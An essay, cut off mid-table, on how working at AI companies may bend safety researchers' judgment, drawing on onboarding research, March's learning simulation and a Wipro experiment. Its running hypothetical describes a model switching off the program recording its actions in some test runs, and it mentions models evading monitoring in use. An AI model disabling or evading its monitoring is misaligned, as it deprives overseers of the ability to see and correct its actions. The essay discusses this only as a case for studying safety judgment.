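# Protecting the independent judgment of AI safety researchers who work inside AI companies

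## How joining an AI company can change a safety researcher's judgment

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because those companies have the models, the computing power and many of the colleagues that the work requires. This puts researchers in an awkward position, because they assess the risks of products made by the employer that trains, pays and promotes them. Here, independent judgment means reaching the conclusion the evidence supports, and being able to state it, whether or not the employer welcomes it.

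Suppose a researcher is in her third month at an AI company that plans to release a new model in nine days. She has been giving the model long programming tasks while a second program records what it does. In 4 of 100 runs, the model turns off the recording and then continues the task. The engineers who built the test think a clumsy instruction is the cause, and they may be right, since models do odd things in badly built tests. Finding out would take about three weeks. She can recommend a delay or let the release go ahead with a note in the file. Before she took the job, she would have asked for the three weeks without much thought. Now she hesitates, and even she isn't sure whether her judgment has improved or she has just become more comfortable at the company.

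### Learning the job and learning the outlook

A safety researcher who joins an AI company goes through what scholars of organizations call organizational socialization and businesses usually call onboarding. *Socialization practices and their consequences* (Epstein, 1983) describes how newcomers come to function in an organization by absorbing its norms, values and attitudes, a process that begins at the recruiting interview and continues well after the first day. Part of it is "unfreezing", in which experiences at the organization unsettle assumptions the newcomer arrived with. Most of this is harmless and much of it is necessary, because the researcher has to learn which tests are reliable and whom to ask when one breaks. But the same people, often in the same conversations, also teach her what counts as a worrying result.

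Most later work builds on Van Maanen and Schein's *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977, final version 1979). It describes pairs of opposite tactics, such as bringing newcomers in as a group or one at a time, and giving them an experienced predecessor to imitate or leaving them without one. Later researchers grouped these tactics into two broad styles. Standard (or institutionalized) onboarding brings newcomers in together, through a fixed programme led by experienced insiders, so that they learn the organization's way of doing things. Individualized onboarding brings them in separately, with little set programme, so that they work out much of the role themselves. Standard onboarding should lead more newcomers to a custodial role orientation, in which they accept the job as their predecessors defined it. Individualized onboarding should lead more of them to an innovative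 one, in which they change the job's methods or aims. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, found roughly this pattern among business graduates in new jobs, but they also found benefits of standard onboarding that any reform would have to weigh.

Avoiding the group programme may not be enough to protect a safety researcher's independent judgment. In Epstein's account of the theory, one-to-one socialization can lead to either conformity or independence, depending on the mentor's outlook, and mentors who think alike will produce newcomers who think alike, even if they train each one separately. A researcher who skips the induction course and spends three months working beside one senior colleague may absorb more of the company's views than she would have in a lecture room.

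An innovative role orientation is also different from independent judgment. A newcomer could redesign every safety test at the company and never question how much risk the company accepts, while another could run her predecessor's tests unchanged and still report a bad result. An older idea of Schein's, which Epstein also recounts, better describes independent judgment. Between the conformist, who accepts all of an organization's norms, and the rebel, who rejects them all, Schein places a person who accepts only the norms the organization cannot do without. The difficulty for a safety researcher is deciding which norms those are. Keeping the model's internal files secret is probably one of them, but believing that the company must stay ahead of its rivals is not necessarily one.

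### Four routes of influence

A company can affect a researcher's conclusions through shared assumptions, through friendship and identity, through money and career, and through control over information. A measure that addresses one of these influences may do nothing about the others.

Shared assumptions are the hardest to notice because nobody argues for them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described one in a public thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* carried in Turkish and Croatian translation. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel bound to build the technology themselves despite the risk. If the researcher with her 4 runs worked in that setting, a three-week delay would look to her like giving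 a less careful competitor three weeks. She would need more evidence before asking for a delay, even though her colleagues had not disputed the test result.

The assumption that someone else will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) anyway might also be true. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025, held a version of it before he arrived. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence appeals to this possibility, and added that a coordinated halt could in principle solve the problem. So a researcher who shares the assumption with her colleagues did not necessarily get it from them, but she should worry if she no longer considers a halt.

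Friendship also affects the researcher's decision, because the delay would fall on people she knows, perhaps including the colleague who helped her find a flat. She has also begun to say "we" when she talks about the company. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area almost always has close friends, and often partners, working in the same office or at a leading AI company. People outside the company can have these ties too. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has a founder and several researchers who came from the companies it assesses. Having another organization pay the researcher's salary would therefore not by itself remove this influence. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide for people who want to reduce the risks, advises them to keep friends outside the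 company so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success.

Financial incentives can also affect a researcher's judgment. Employees usually own their company stock only after a waiting period, when it "vests". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic; he had been there four months, and the stock vests at six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His case shows that leaving can cost an employee money, but it is little evidence of how often this keeps others from leaving. 80,000 Hours uses the phrase "golden handcuffs" for people who stay longer than they think they should. It also notes that until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company after they left.

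Owning company stock gives a safety researcher a more direct conflict of interest than pay in general. A reader of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his own evaluation might one day find further training or deployment unsafe. Carlsmith had said that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford both to leave and to see the stock lose value, and he admitted that some risk of distortion remained. He also distinguished shares in one's own employer from shares in the AI industry at large, because a person with influence over a company's safety decisions can directly affect how the company trades safety against the value of that person's equity.

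Unlike the other influences, control over information can mislead a researcher whose reasoning is sound. The company controls both what she sees and what she can tell others. Her 4 runs might mean little if earlier models did the same thing and caused no trouble, but she can check only if someone gives her access to the earlier results, and companies have reasons to keep sensitive material among senior staff. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. The more important effect, in his account, was that researchers did not start projects when they expected a refusal. Such review therefore affects what evidence is produced, and readers of the published papers cannot tell what is missing. This is one anonymous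 person's account of one company, and publication terms vary. Carlsmith negotiated his in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

### Capture, silence and a warranted change of mind

If the researcher lets the release go ahead, an observer who knows only this cannot tell why. She may have lost her independent judgment, so that 4 runs in 100 no longer seem odd to her because nobody around her finds them odd. People often call this capture. She may still believe the company should wait but have kept quiet. Or her colleagues may have shown her, say, 3,000 earlier runs in which the same clumsy instruction produced the same behaviour, and the evidence does favour release.

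A researcher can move towards the company's view without having been captured. 80,000 Hours distinguishes changing your mind because of the influence of the people around you from changing it because of their good arguments, and allows that the second leaves you with better beliefs. Carlsmith would not commit in advance to learning nothing that would bring his views closer to those of Anthropic's staff. That seems right, because a researcher whom no inside evidence could persuade would not meet the definition of independent judgment either.

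Silence needs separate treatment because a researcher who has kept her judgment needs protection when she speaks, and better information will not help her. According to Yeniçağ's account of Coxon's thread, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable but voice fear in private. He named nobody, so readers cannot check the claim. If he is even partly right, public statements are a poor guide to what people inside believe. Fear of dismissal is one plausible reason for guarded speech, and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 are directly relevant to it.

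Some insiders remain critical of their company and say so publicly. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). When Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

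To tell these cases apart, the researcher could write down forecasts before her first day and leave a dated copy with somebody outside the company. The forecasts should be specific enough for her and others to compare with her later conduct, such as "I would delay a release if a model disabled its monitoring in more than 1 run in 100" rather than "I worry about loss of control." A year later, she would answer the same questions again, in confidence, to the person who holds the copy. If her private answers have not changed but her official recommendations have softened, she is keeping quiet about her concerns.

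If the researcher's private answers have changed, the next step is to show the evidence that changed her mind to outsiders of similar skill who have no stake in the company. For example, she might have joined thinking there was a 30 per cent chance that a model of this type would evade its monitoring in real use, and now say 10 per cent. Outsiders who also started at 30 per cent then read the same evidence. If their estimate falls to 12 per cent, the evidence accounts for 18 of the 20 points, and her change of mind looks warranted. If it falls only to 28 per cent, the evidence accounts for 2 points, and something else probably caused the rest. Events can also settle part of the question. Mint reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. His objection was a prediction about what the pressure to win would do, so later events could show it to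 be wrong.

All of this has limits. The company may be unable to release the file, or may choose what goes into it, which brings back the problem of controlled information. Insiders also know things that are never written in a file, such as which tests tend to break. Outsiders have their own social circle, too. Transformer describes a safety community, much of it outside the companies, whose members live and socialize with one another and can mistake groupthink for truth. If the outsiders all learned the subject from the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

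Comparing insiders with outsiders at one moment would be even worse, because companies hire for agreement. The supervisors Epstein interviewed at a computer firm picked recruits for their fit with the company, and 80,000 Hours warns that staff at AI companies are selected for their belief in the company's decisions. People who stop believing may leave, as Coxon did. Hiring and departures would both make the remaining employees look reassured even if the job had changed nobody's mind. A study would have to question the same people before and after they join to account for hiring, and keep questioning those who quit to account for departures.

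Carlsmith's essay comes close to a public baseline of this kind. Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and said he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. Anyone can ask him again later and compare his answers. But "double digits" covers anything from 10 to 99 per cent, and he named no test result at which he would oppose a release.

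### Whether safety researchers should join at all

Some critics think that no safeguard can work and that the only sensible course is to stay away. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people who had joined in the hope of influencing a company that they were deluded and should quit. Other opponents of joining give a longer argument. They say safety work at an AI company does harm because it helps to justify building ever more powerful models while the hard problems stay unsolved, so a researcher who refuses to work on capabilities still contributes to that harm. They also make an argument about judgment, in which they go through the things an insider might hope to do.

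Critics argue that raising the alarm from inside a company is hard. Senior people get sensitive information first, so a newcomer may never see the decisive evidence. An employee can usually raise an alarm only once, because the company can then keep him or her away from important work, and this encourages waiting. The evidence will also probably be ambiguous, such as a problem that appears in 4 runs out of 100, rather than clear proof. These critics think steering the company from within is no easier, because the researcher would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its commercial interests and withstand the reaction. They can point to OpenAI, where several senior members of the "superalignment" team left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, the company had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had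 publicly promised, and it dissolved the team after the departures.

The case for joining starts with access to stronger models, more computing power, and the people who would have to adopt the research. 80,000 Hours concludes that roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk can be among the best available, if the person is ready to leave. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) made the more modest claim that even at a company that cares little about safety, ten staff with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful about it. He added that people outside could do research for them to use. A commenter in the thread *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* replied that Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources such staff would have at a rushed and unreasonable developer.

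The commenter may well be right about resources, but Shlegeris's scenario makes independent judgment more important, however small the budget is. If a great deal of outside research has to pass through ten employees before the company uses any of it, anything that distorts their judgment also distorts how the company uses that research.

A related argument is that if worried people decline these jobs, less worried people will take them. 80,000 Hours is wary of using this argument to excuse harmful work, because a company makes an offer to the candidate it expects to do the work better than the next in line. If a job reduces risk, the same point is a reason to accept it, but only as long as the researcher still cares about what she cared about when the company hired her, and the critics deny that she will.

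Critics who say that joining an AI company will corrupt a researcher are wrong if they mean every researcher. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and left alarmed, and Hubinger says critical things while employed. These two cases don't show how often researchers are corrupted, because people who have quietly come to share their company's view are less visible than public dissenters. Coxon is also an imperfect example because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not hired to judge its risks.

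The dispute over whether safety researchers should join AI companies depends partly on whether any arrangement can protect their judgment without unacceptable drawbacks. If one can, the objection that joining corrupts their judgment loses much of its force, but the objection that their work speeds up dangerous technology is unaffected. The argument for joining would weaken if outsiders could get access comparable to what employees have.

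The arrangements worth examining come from universities, auditing, nuclear regulation, diplomacy and other fields, and their designers rarely had onboarding in mind. One exception is an experiment on onboarding at the Indian company Wipro. The others have to be judged by which of the four routes they close. Replacing an auditor every few years, for instance, might limit friendships between auditors and clients, but it doesn't change who controls the auditor's report.

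## The benefits of standard onboarding, and a model of what it can cost

Keeping a safety researcher out of her company's ordinary onboarding also denies her its benefits, which scholars have measured for forty years. Newcomers who report a structured start tend to understand their jobs better, feel more accepted and think less about leaving. Scholars have given much less attention to the possible harm to newcomers' judgment, and few studies examine whether they still challenge how things are done. The best-known argument that an organization loses something when everyone quickly adopts its views comes from a computer simulation that James March published in 1991.

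### What newcomers gain from a structured start

*Socialization tactics, self-efficacy, and newcomers' adjustments to organizations* (Jones, 1986) turned Van Maanen and Schein's theory into what became the field's standard questionnaire. The questionnaire covers six features of an induction: whether newcomers go through it as a group, whether it takes place away from ordinary work, whether it follows a set sequence, whether it has a known timetable, whether experienced colleagues act as role models, and whether the organization affirms the newcomer's existing identity or tries to strip it away. Standard onboarding scores high on all six.

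Jones surveyed 102 business graduates who were starting new jobs. Each onboarding feature went with less role ambiguity, meaning less confusion about what the job required, but some of these links were much stronger than others. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures have no tendency to rise or fall together. Role ambiguity correlated at −.59 with having role models, but at only −.28 with going through the programme as a group. These figures appear in the *Supplemental Material* to a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), Pang, Song and colleagues (2026), *Capitalizing on Proactive Personality Over Organizational Socialization Tactics in Newcomer Learning*.

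As the theory predicts for role orientation, Jones also found that graduates who reported standard onboarding were more likely to accept the job as they found it, especially if they had started with little confidence in their own ability. This is mildly reassuring about experienced AI researchers, who rarely lack confidence. But a researcher can be sure that she runs tests well and much less sure that her colleagues are wrong about how much risk is acceptable.

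Ashforth and Saks, who found a similar link with role orientation, questioned their graduates four and ten months into their jobs. Those who reported standard onboarding also had fewer symptoms of stress, less conflict between the demands on them and weaker intentions to quit. Graduates with individualized onboarding rated their own performance higher, perhaps because they performed better or perhaps only because they had no predecessor to compare themselves with.

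Two later papers, both from 2007, pooled studies like these. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, by Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, combined 70 samples. *Socialization tactics and newcomer adjustment*, by Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina, combined 30 articles on onboarding tactics alone. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a summary for American child-welfare agencies, describes the links reported in both papers as moderate for satisfaction, commitment and intention to quit, and modest for performance and actual departures. Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina also confirmed that standard onboarding goes with a custodial role orientation.

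*New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest recent figures, drawn from 183 samples. It reports correlations for standard onboarding as a whole and for three parts of it.

| What newcomers reported | Understanding the role | Acceptance by colleagues | Confidence in doing the tasks | Sense of fitting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard onboarding as a whole | .40 | .26 | .24 | .37 |
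| Group induction away from ordinary work | .26 | .30 | .10 | .17 |
| Set sequence and timetable | .43 | .24 | .23 | .36 |
| Role models and affirmation of identity | .46 | .38 | .29 | .47 |

The correlation of .40 for understanding the role comes from 18 samples with 4,502 people, and the .26 for acceptance by colleagues comes from 13 samples with 3,714. By the convention that Bauer and colleagues use, a correlation above .26 is large for research on work, but "large" can mislead. Suppose both measures follow a bell curve, and newcomers are split into two halves by how standard their onboarding was. With a correlation of .40, about 63 of every 100 people in the more standard half would understand their role better than the typical newcomer, compared with 37 of every 100 in the other half. (The share in the more standard half is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.) For acceptance, the numbers would be 58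 and 42. These differences are useful, but the less standard half would still include many well-adjusted people, and the other half many confused ones.

The pattern is similar for commitment and quitting. Bauer and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates what each factor adds when the others, including the newcomer's personality and support from colleagues, are held equal. Standard onboarding still had a direct link of .21 with commitment to the organization and −.18 with intention to quit. Its direct link with performance, as rated by other people, was .04, too small to distinguish from zero.

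Most of these studies measure whether people intend to leave, and many who think about leaving stay. Acceptance by colleagues correlates at −.27 with intention to quit but at only −.12 with actually quitting. Bauer and colleagues cite one estimate that about a third of newcomers leave in their first year. At that rate, a correlation of −.12 means that roughly 29 of every 100 better-accepted newcomers leave, compared with 38 of every 100 of the rest.

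Allen (2006), in *Do organizational socialization tactics influence newcomer embeddedness and turnover?*, studied actual departures among new staff of a large financial services company. Newcomers who were more embedded in the organization, with more ties to it and more to lose by going, were less likely to leave, and some onboarding tactics appeared to reduce departures by embedding people. This is good for an employer but has a drawback for a safety researcher, because the friends and unvested stock that embed her can also bias her judgment. A company that judged its onboarding by retention would count her reluctance to leave as a good sign whatever caused it.

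### Which parts could a company drop?

The table suggests that a company could drop part of standard onboarding without losing much. Putting newcomers through a group programme away from their work has the weakest link with three of the four measures, and almost none with confidence in doing the tasks. The exception is acceptance by colleagues. In countries that Bauer and colleagues class as individualistic, including the United States, the correlation between the group programme and acceptance was .35, compared with .13 in more collectivist countries. An American company that dropped the programme might therefore have safety researchers who are competent but somewhat less accepted by their colleagues.

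Role models and affirmation of identity are associated with the greatest benefits, but they probably have opposite effects on independent judgment. Role models tend to pass on their outlook along with the job, whereas newcomers whose identity is affirmed learn that the company values what they brought with them. Van Maanen and Schein expected affirmation to encourage innovation. Jones grouped it with standard onboarding, and most researchers have followed him, so a high score for "standard" onboarding can partly reflect treatment that supports independence. The experiment at Wipro separates these elements better than any questionnaire can.

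Support from one experienced colleague may do more good than the rest of the onboarding programme. Bauer and colleagues call mentoring and support arguably the most important contributor to successful onboarding, and in their model it had the strongest link with acceptance of any factor (.27, against .11 for standard onboarding). So a safety researcher with a good mentor could skip much of the official programme and still do well, but much would then depend on the mentor's outlook, as Epstein warned.

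A newcomer may also be able to make up for a missing programme through her own initiative. *Capitalizing on Proactive Personality* covered 85 samples with 24,293 participants. It found a correlation of .35 between how much newcomers learned and proactive personality, a general tendency to take the initiative. The correlation between learning and onboarding tactics was .28, after correcting for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished. *Sculptures or Sculptors?*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, instead found that the organization's tactics had a larger effect than newcomers' own initiative, although initiative mattered relatively more in recent studies. The two papers did not measure quite the same thing, and neither shows that an energetic researcher would do as well without a programme as with one.

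Standard onboarding doesn't seem to make newcomers passive, either. The *Supplemental Material* to *Capitalizing on Proactive Personality* reports that it correlated with proactive behaviour at .29 among people with previous work experience and at .39 among people in their first jobs. But much of this behaviour consists of asking for information, seeking feedback and getting to know colleagues. A researcher can do all of this energetically and use it to learn what everyone else already thinks.

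### What the correlations cannot settle

None of these correlations shows that standard onboarding caused the benefits. Well-run companies may have both a good induction and clearly defined jobs, and a newcomer who likes her colleagues may describe the same induction more kindly than one who doesn't. Most studies cannot rule out these explanations, because newcomers were not randomly assigned to different kinds of onboarding.

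The questionnaire makes the problem worse. One of Jones's items asks whether other newcomers have been "instrumental in helping me to understand my job requirements". Bauer and colleagues point out that the answer is weak evidence of what the organization did and already includes part of the result the questionnaire is supposed to predict. Many studies also survey only one person from each organization, so researchers cannot distinguish a difference between two companies from a difference between two people's opinions.

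The timing of the surveys may also make onboarding look better than it is. In the studies that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, newcomers had been in their jobs for nearly three months on average when first surveyed. The review describes work by Boswell and colleagues, who found that satisfaction with a new job peaks at about three months and then declines. The researcher with the 4 runs in 100 is also in her third month, so if she is typical, she has to decide about the release at about the time she is most satisfied with her job.

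These newcomers also differ from most AI safety researchers. The newcomers' average age was 28, and only 12 per cent of the studies concerned engineers, IT staff or other high-tech workers. Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina found stronger effects among recent graduates than among other newcomers. Researchers who arrive after ten years at a university may benefit less from standard onboarding than the averages suggest, but it may also do them less harm.

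The more serious gap is in what the studies count as success. A safety researcher who knew exactly which results her manager would rather not read about would score highly for understanding her role, and her performance rating would come from someone else at the company. The 2024 review pools results on satisfaction, commitment, quitting, performance and well-being, but not on role innovation, so the evidence on whether onboarding reduces role innovation is mostly older and thinner than the evidence on the benefits. No correlation in the table measures independent judgment itself.

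### Conforming first in order to disagree later

Fitting in might still help a safety researcher to speak up. Coworkers are more likely to listen to someone they accept, and their hostility can do real damage. Bauer and colleagues report that, in the few samples that measured it, hostility from coworkers or managers correlated at −.42 with acceptance and −.50 with confidence in doing the tasks. If a researcher objects to everything in her first month, her coworkers may soon refuse to show her how the tests work.

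The psychologist Edwin Hollander gave this idea its classic form in *Conformity, status, and idiosyncrasy credit* (1958). In his theory, members of a group earn credit, meaning the good opinion of the others, by showing competence and meeting the group's expectations. They use it up by doing things the group disapproves of. A member with plenty of credit can break a norm and keep her standing, while a newcomer who breaks the same norm loses what little standing she has. On this view, the researcher should spend her first months being useful and agreeable, and save her objections for a release that really worries her.

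Hollander tested the theory in *Competence and conformity in the acceptance of influence* (1960). Small groups of male engineering students played fifteen rounds of a game in which they had to agree on a choice. One member of each group secretly worked for Hollander and knew the best answer in all but four rounds. In some groups he broke the agreed procedure from the start, for instance by speaking out of turn or questioning majority rule, while in others he followed it at first and broke it later. The groups took his advice more often as he kept being right, but he had less influence if he had broken the rules early. If he had conformed first, breaking them later did not reduce his influence and may have increased it.

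Other experiments complicated the advice. *On "status-liability"* (Wiggins, Dill and Schwartz, 1965) found that groups tolerated misconduct by high-status members only up to a point. When the misconduct seriously harmed the group, they punished a high-status offender more severely than one of middling status. *Social influence by group members with minority opinions* (Bray, Johnson and Chilstrom, 1982) compared Hollander's strategy of conforming first with disagreeing consistently from the beginning. Both strategies shifted the majority's opinion. Conforming first worked better among men but had no clear advantage among women.

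The limit on tolerance is a problem for the researcher because her most important objection is also the one that hurts her colleagues most. They may forgive her for criticizing a badly written test and still resent a three-week delay to a major release. Her accumulated credit would then let her disagree about other things, but it would not cover the objection she had been saving it for.

A safety researcher who spends a year being agreeable to earn a hearing may come to agree with the group, and Hollander's experiment also leaves out this danger, which concerns such a researcher most. The man who conformed was acting, and he knew the right answers before the game began, so going along with the group for fifteen rounds could not change his mind. The experiment therefore tests whether a group will listen to someone who used to conform, but not whether a person who conforms sincerely will still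 have any disagreement to voice.

She can reduce that risk by choosing what to conform about. The rules that Hollander's assistant broke concerned how the group worked, not the right answer. A safety researcher could follow the company's conventions on code, paperwork and meetings, and build up credit by fixing other people's tests, while stating her view of the risks from the first week. Competence also earns credit without requiring her to pretend. Even so, under the theory she always has a reason to wait, because credit she doesn't spend on this release will be there for the next one.

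### March's model of mutual learning

The evidence so far concerns individual newcomers. An organization might also lose something that no newcomer notices. To show how, March's *Exploration and exploitation in organizational learning* (1991) simulates an organization whose members learn from its accepted beliefs while those beliefs change in response to the members.

The simulation begins with an external reality, a list of facts that are each either +1 or −1. These can stand for the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain kind of test failure predicts trouble in real use. Each person has a belief about every question, which is set at random to +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) at the start. The organization also has a set of beliefs, which March calls its code. The code stands for the procedures, rules and received wisdom that a newcomer would learn in onboarding, and it starts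 at 0 on every question.

In each period, people learn from the code. Wherever the code contains a belief that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with a fixed probability, *p*₁, called the rate of socialization. If *p*₁ is .9, people adopt nearly all of these differing beliefs in one period, and if it is .1, they keep most of their own.

The code changes in the same period, but only in response to people who are right about more questions than it is. If the better-informed people who disagree with the code on a question outnumber those who agree by *k*, the code switches to their prevailing view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is the code's learning rate. A larger margin makes a change more likely, and if the two sides are equal, the code's position on that question stays the same.

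One round with three people and four questions shows what can go wrong. To keep the scoring simple, suppose the true answer to every question is +1. Suppose also that the organization has been running long enough for its code to include answers to some of the questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
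| Ben | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Dora | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| The code | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |

Ana and Dora each have three right answers and the code has two, so the code learns from them and not from Ben. They both disagree with the code on question 2, which gives a margin of 2. If *p*₂ is .5, the code has a 1 − .5², or .75, chance of correcting its answer to that question. It has the same chance of picking up the right answer to question 3. On questions 1 and 4, one of the two women agrees with the code and the other does not, so the code's answers stay the same.

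Meanwhile Ana and Dora are learning from the code. Suppose socialization is fast, with *p*₁ at .9. Ana will probably correct her mistake on question 4, and Dora will probably form the right opinion on question 1. But each also has a .9 chance of giving up the right answer to question 2, because the code still has the wrong one. The chance that both give it up is .9 × .9, or .81.

There is about a 1 in 5 chance (.25 × .81) that the code fails to learn the right answer to question 2 in the same round that Ana and Dora both abandon it. Ben already had it wrong, so nobody in the organization would then know the right answer. Nobody would rediscover it either, because people in the model never check their beliefs against reality themselves. With slow socialization, where *p*₁ is .1, the chance falls to 1 in 400 (.25 × .01). In nearly every other case, at least one person still holds the right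 answer, and the code gets another chance to learn it.

A test of individual knowledge could easily miss the loss. If Ana and Dora each adopt the code's answers to both questions where they differ from it, each would look better adjusted and still have three right answers, having lost one and gained another. Only someone who compared the three sets of answers would see that no one in the organization was still right about question 2.

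### Slow learners and new arrivals

March ran the simulation with 50 people and 30 questions, and averaged the results over many runs. The organization learned the most when people learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from people. Slow learners kept their unusual beliefs long enough for the code to pick up the correct ones. When everybody learned quickly, they soon agreed with one another and with the code, and learning stopped while some of the shared beliefs were still wrong.

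Uneven socialization could also help. March found that an organization with a mix of fast and slow learners could know more than one in which everybody learned at the same intermediate rate. That would support giving most staff the usual onboarding and treating a few safety researchers differently. But those researchers would stay wrong about some things for longer, while everyone else benefited from what they got right. If Ana learns slowly, she stays wrong about question 4 long after her colleagues have got it right. A manager who judged her by that mistake might not notice that the organization had learned the answer to question 2 from her.

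March then let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were also random. On average the newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but they were more likely to know something that was missing from the code. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover therefore raised the code's knowledge, but with very high turnover people left before much of what they knew could be added to the code. When socialization was slow, turnover only did harm, because the organization already had enough variety and was losing experience. So individualized onboarding and frequently replacing staff may be alternative ways to maintain variety. A company that did both could have safety researchers with plenty of fresh ideas but little knowledge of its models.

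Turnover also helped in a version of March's model where the true answers occasionally changed. An organization with stable membership learned for a while and then slowly fell behind, because its members had come to agree and none of them noticed the changes. A steady flow of newcomers kept its knowledge from decaying. AI companies are closer to this version than to the one with fixed answers, since a test that caught dangerous behaviour in one AI model may miss it in the next. By preventing departures, onboarding saves a company money and retains experience, but some of those departures would have made room for a person who doubted an outdated test.

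In March's original model, people learn only from the code, not directly from one another. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Miller, Zhao and Calantone, 2006) lets people learn from their colleagues too, and includes knowledge that can't be written down. This matters for any attempt to slow socialization by cancelling the official programme. A safety researcher who never attends the induction course still talks to colleagues who did, and she has to learn much of what she needs to know about the company's tests from them because it isn't written down.

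Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010), in *Balancing exploration and exploitation through structural design*, divided a simulated organization into small groups and varied the number of connections between them. The organization did best when the groups were mostly separate but had a few links. Complete isolation kept good ideas from spreading, and too many links made everyone think alike before the better ideas had caught on. In an AI company, this would favour a safety team that works somewhat apart from the people who build the models but talks to them regularly. This arrangement changes whom a safety researcher listens to without limiting how quickly she can learn the job.

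These simulations all concern an organization's long-run knowledge, but a company may have to make a safety decision sooner. An organization with slow socialization eventually learns more, but it learns more slowly at first. The researcher whose company plans a release in nine days might do better with colleagues who have all mastered the current tests, even if some of those tests are wrong. Nobody has measured *p*₁ in an AI company either. Standard onboarding probably raises it, but a correlation with a questionnaire score can't show by how much.

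March's model also assumes that the code learns only from people who are right about more questions than it is. No company can select people this way. An AI company cannot look up the true answers about a model's dangers and rank its staff accordingly, so it might instead listen to the most senior people, or to those whose earlier advice led to successful products. The slow learners could then hold on to their correct beliefs for years without any effect on the code.

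People in the model are also always honest. They have no salaries or stock, they cannot be fired, and the code reads their beliefs directly. Ana loses a correct belief only by sincerely changing her mind. An employee at an AI company could keep a correct belief but say nothing, because a delay would cost her friends their bonuses or because she feared for her job. Slower onboarding might preserve her opinion, but it would not get her to voice it when the company decides on a release.

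## Onboarding built around the individual: the Wipro experiment

An employer can change what happens on a newcomer's first day, though it can't set a rate of socialization as March did in his simulation. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best*, changed one hour of the first day at Wipro BPO, an Indian company that answers telephone and chat enquiries for other firms. Newcomers who spent that hour on their own strengths were more likely to still be there about six months later than those who spent it on the company's strengths.

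### One hour on the first day

Wipro's newcomers helped callers with things like printers and airline tickets. Many burned out within months, and annual turnover in Indian call centres was 50 to 70 per cent. New staff arrived in batches of 15 to 25 and trained together for about fourteen weeks: two on spoken English, six on the customer's products, and six taking real calls under supervision. The experiment did not change these arrangements.

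The experiment covered 605 people who joined between November 2010 and January 2011. Of these, 408 had only Wipro's usual orientation, which dealt mainly with skills and general facts about the firm. The rest, in two groups, had the same orientation plus an extra hour.

For 96 newcomers, the hour focused on them as individuals and had four 15-minute parts. First, a senior manager talked about how working at Wipro would let them express themselves. They then worked alone on a puzzle, imagining they were adrift in a life raft and ranking 15 items by usefulness. Next, they thought about how their choices might differ from other people's and answered written questions such as "What three words best describe you as an individual?" They also described a time when they had acted as they were "born to act", and how they could do so again in this job. Finally, they introduced themselves to their future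 colleagues using these answers. Each newcomer received a badge and two sweatshirts with their own name on them.

For another 101 newcomers, the hour was about Wipro. A senior manager and then an award-winning employee each spoke for 15 minutes about the company's values and why it was outstanding. The newcomers wrote down what made them proud to join and discussed their answers. Their badges and sweatshirts carried the company's name.

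In this comparison, one group heard from a role model and the other had its identity affirmed. Jones's questionnaire counts both practices as standard onboarding, but the comparison separates them. Cable and colleagues criticize the questionnaire for treating individualized onboarding as merely a lack of effort, and they wanted to test a planned alternative. But the people who talked about themselves still arrived in a batch and followed a fixed programme. The experiment therefore tested an addition to standard onboarding and cannot show what happens when newcomers enter separately.

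### Who left, and how far the comparison can be trusted

Cable and colleagues report ratios between the groups' leaving rates, and the numbers of people in this table follow from those ratios.

| First-day programme | Newcomers | Left by 30 May 2011 | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hour about themselves | 96 | 39 | 41% |
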